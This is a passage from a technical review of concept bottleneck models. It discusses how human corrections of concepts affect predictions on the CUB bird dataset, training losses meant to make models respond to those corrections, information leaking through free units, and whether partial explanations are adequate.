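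On CUB, the researchers used the per-image annotations and drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 free units on image features from a frozen CLIP network, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In the table, harm is an increase in average cross-entropy on the test photographs. A dash marks values that they reported only in a plot.

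| Training | Harm after all 50 corrections | Largest harm along the way | Orders with a harmful state | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| L_int and L_mono | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With L_int alone, full correction no longer did harm on average, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding L_mono cut this to 51.4% with almost no change in label accuracy.

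The percentages overstate the problem because any increase in average loss above 0.00000001 counts as harm. The largest harm lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about 0.5% of its value with L_int (0.0054 nats) and by 0.04% with L_mono. These are averages over the test set, however, so improvements on some photographs can offset large harm on others.

The benefits of correction are just as small. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts improves the average loss by only 0.0019 nats, so it would barely change the predictions. One likely reason is that the per-image annotations add little information about the species beyond what CLIP's features already provide. The researchers estimate that 60% to 86% of the uncertainty about the species remained even when the true values of the 50 concepts were known. The models may also have learned to rely on their free units. A model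 can have a low η(S) either because it uses corrections well or because it ignores them, since ignoring a correction never does harm.

L_mono has the same limitation, and it can even penalize a correct response. Suppose the extractor provides no information about the three concepts in the majority example, so the model gives each label a probability of 50%. A person then reports that c₁ is present. The model should raise the probability of a positive label to 75%, which improves its predictions on average. But a quarter of the time the label is negative, and the loss on that example rises by 0.69 nats. L_mono penalizes each such increase without counting the improvements on other examples, which pushes the model to respond less to corrections in general.

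The extra losses also raised the mean squared error of the concept scores, from 0.141 without them to 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both. Verghese and colleagues also report more harm for concept sets that left more of the species unexplained. The association was clear but modest, with an increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in harm after full correction and 0.19 in the share of harmful orders.

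### Updating the side channel

In the proof of Theorem 1, the correction does harm because the free unit doesn't change along with the concept. The model of Marcou and colleagues lets it change. For each input, the extractor predicts an average logit for every concept and free unit, together with a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together. When a person corrects a concept, the model recalculates what the free units should be, given the new value. With a single concept, the expected logit of a free unit moves by

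(covariance of unit and concept / variance of concept) × change in the concept's logit.

If the ratio is 0.5, for example, raising the concept's logit by 4 raises the expected logit of the free unit by 2.

On the 22-concept bird task, this model's accuracy rose from 68.2% with no corrections to over 90% when all the concepts were corrected. The true concepts alone support 84.9% accuracy, so the model combined the corrections with information from its free units. It also did better than the concept embedding model when only a few concepts were corrected.

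L_int was essential when the side channel was large. With 20 free units, correcting concepts improved the model's accuracy even without L_int, though by less. With 500 free units and no L_int, accuracy hardly changed no matter how many concepts were corrected. Adding L_int restored almost all of the improvement. Concept AUC was similar in all these models, so it did not show that one model's label predictions barely depended on its concepts.

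The experiments do not isolate the benefit of updating the free units, because the researchers did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one whose free units stay fixed. They note that the update has little effect when the learned covariance between concepts and free units is weak. They also corrected concepts in random order and reported average accuracy, which can rise steadily even if some orders temporarily lower accuracy.

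### Whether a partial explanation is enough

These results show that leakage does not always ruin corrections. A model can carry a great deal of information outside its named concepts and still improve when a person corrects those concepts, if training has prepared it for corrections and the corrections leave the extra information intact. Ordinary bottleneck models often meet neither condition. Almudévar and colleagues found that the error of these models can even rise when a person corrects several concepts, which they attribute to leaked information.

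Responding to corrections is only a proxy for faithful reasoning, though. It shows that a concept can influence the label, not that the concept was the reason for a particular prediction. Researchers also disagree about which response is desirable. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept embedding models lose little accuracy when a person gets a few corrections wrong, and count this as protection against human error. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) treats a weak response to wrong concepts as a sign that the model bypasses its bottleneck. When every concept was set to the wrong value, concept embedding models lost less accuracy than the model the paper proposes as more faithful.

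The position paper replies that a partial explanation is still useful. Experts often explain their own decisions only in part, and a strict model with an incomplete concept list can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point rests on confusing the prediction with the true label. In the majority example, a strict model that sees c₁ present and c₂ absent gives each label a probability of 50%, and the two concepts fully explain that prediction. They don't explain why the true label is positive, but the model doesn't predict that it is. A leaky model that confidently predicts "positive" in the same situation is more accurate, but nothing shown to the user explains its confidence.

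The paper also sets aside two safety concerns, misleading cues and unfamiliar inputs, because they affect neural networks in general. Both problems still affect users, though it may be sensible to research them separately. For example, concept embedding models respond less well to corrections on noisy images, and *V-CEM* (2025) reports that a modified version responds better.

The value of a partial explanation depends on whether the user can tell that it is partial. If a model recommends a cancer treatment because of signs of spread that its concept list omits, showing only the tumor grade is misleading. One way to reveal this is to use the off switch that Debot and Marra describe, so that the model makes its recommendation with and without the side channel and can alert the clinician when the two differ.
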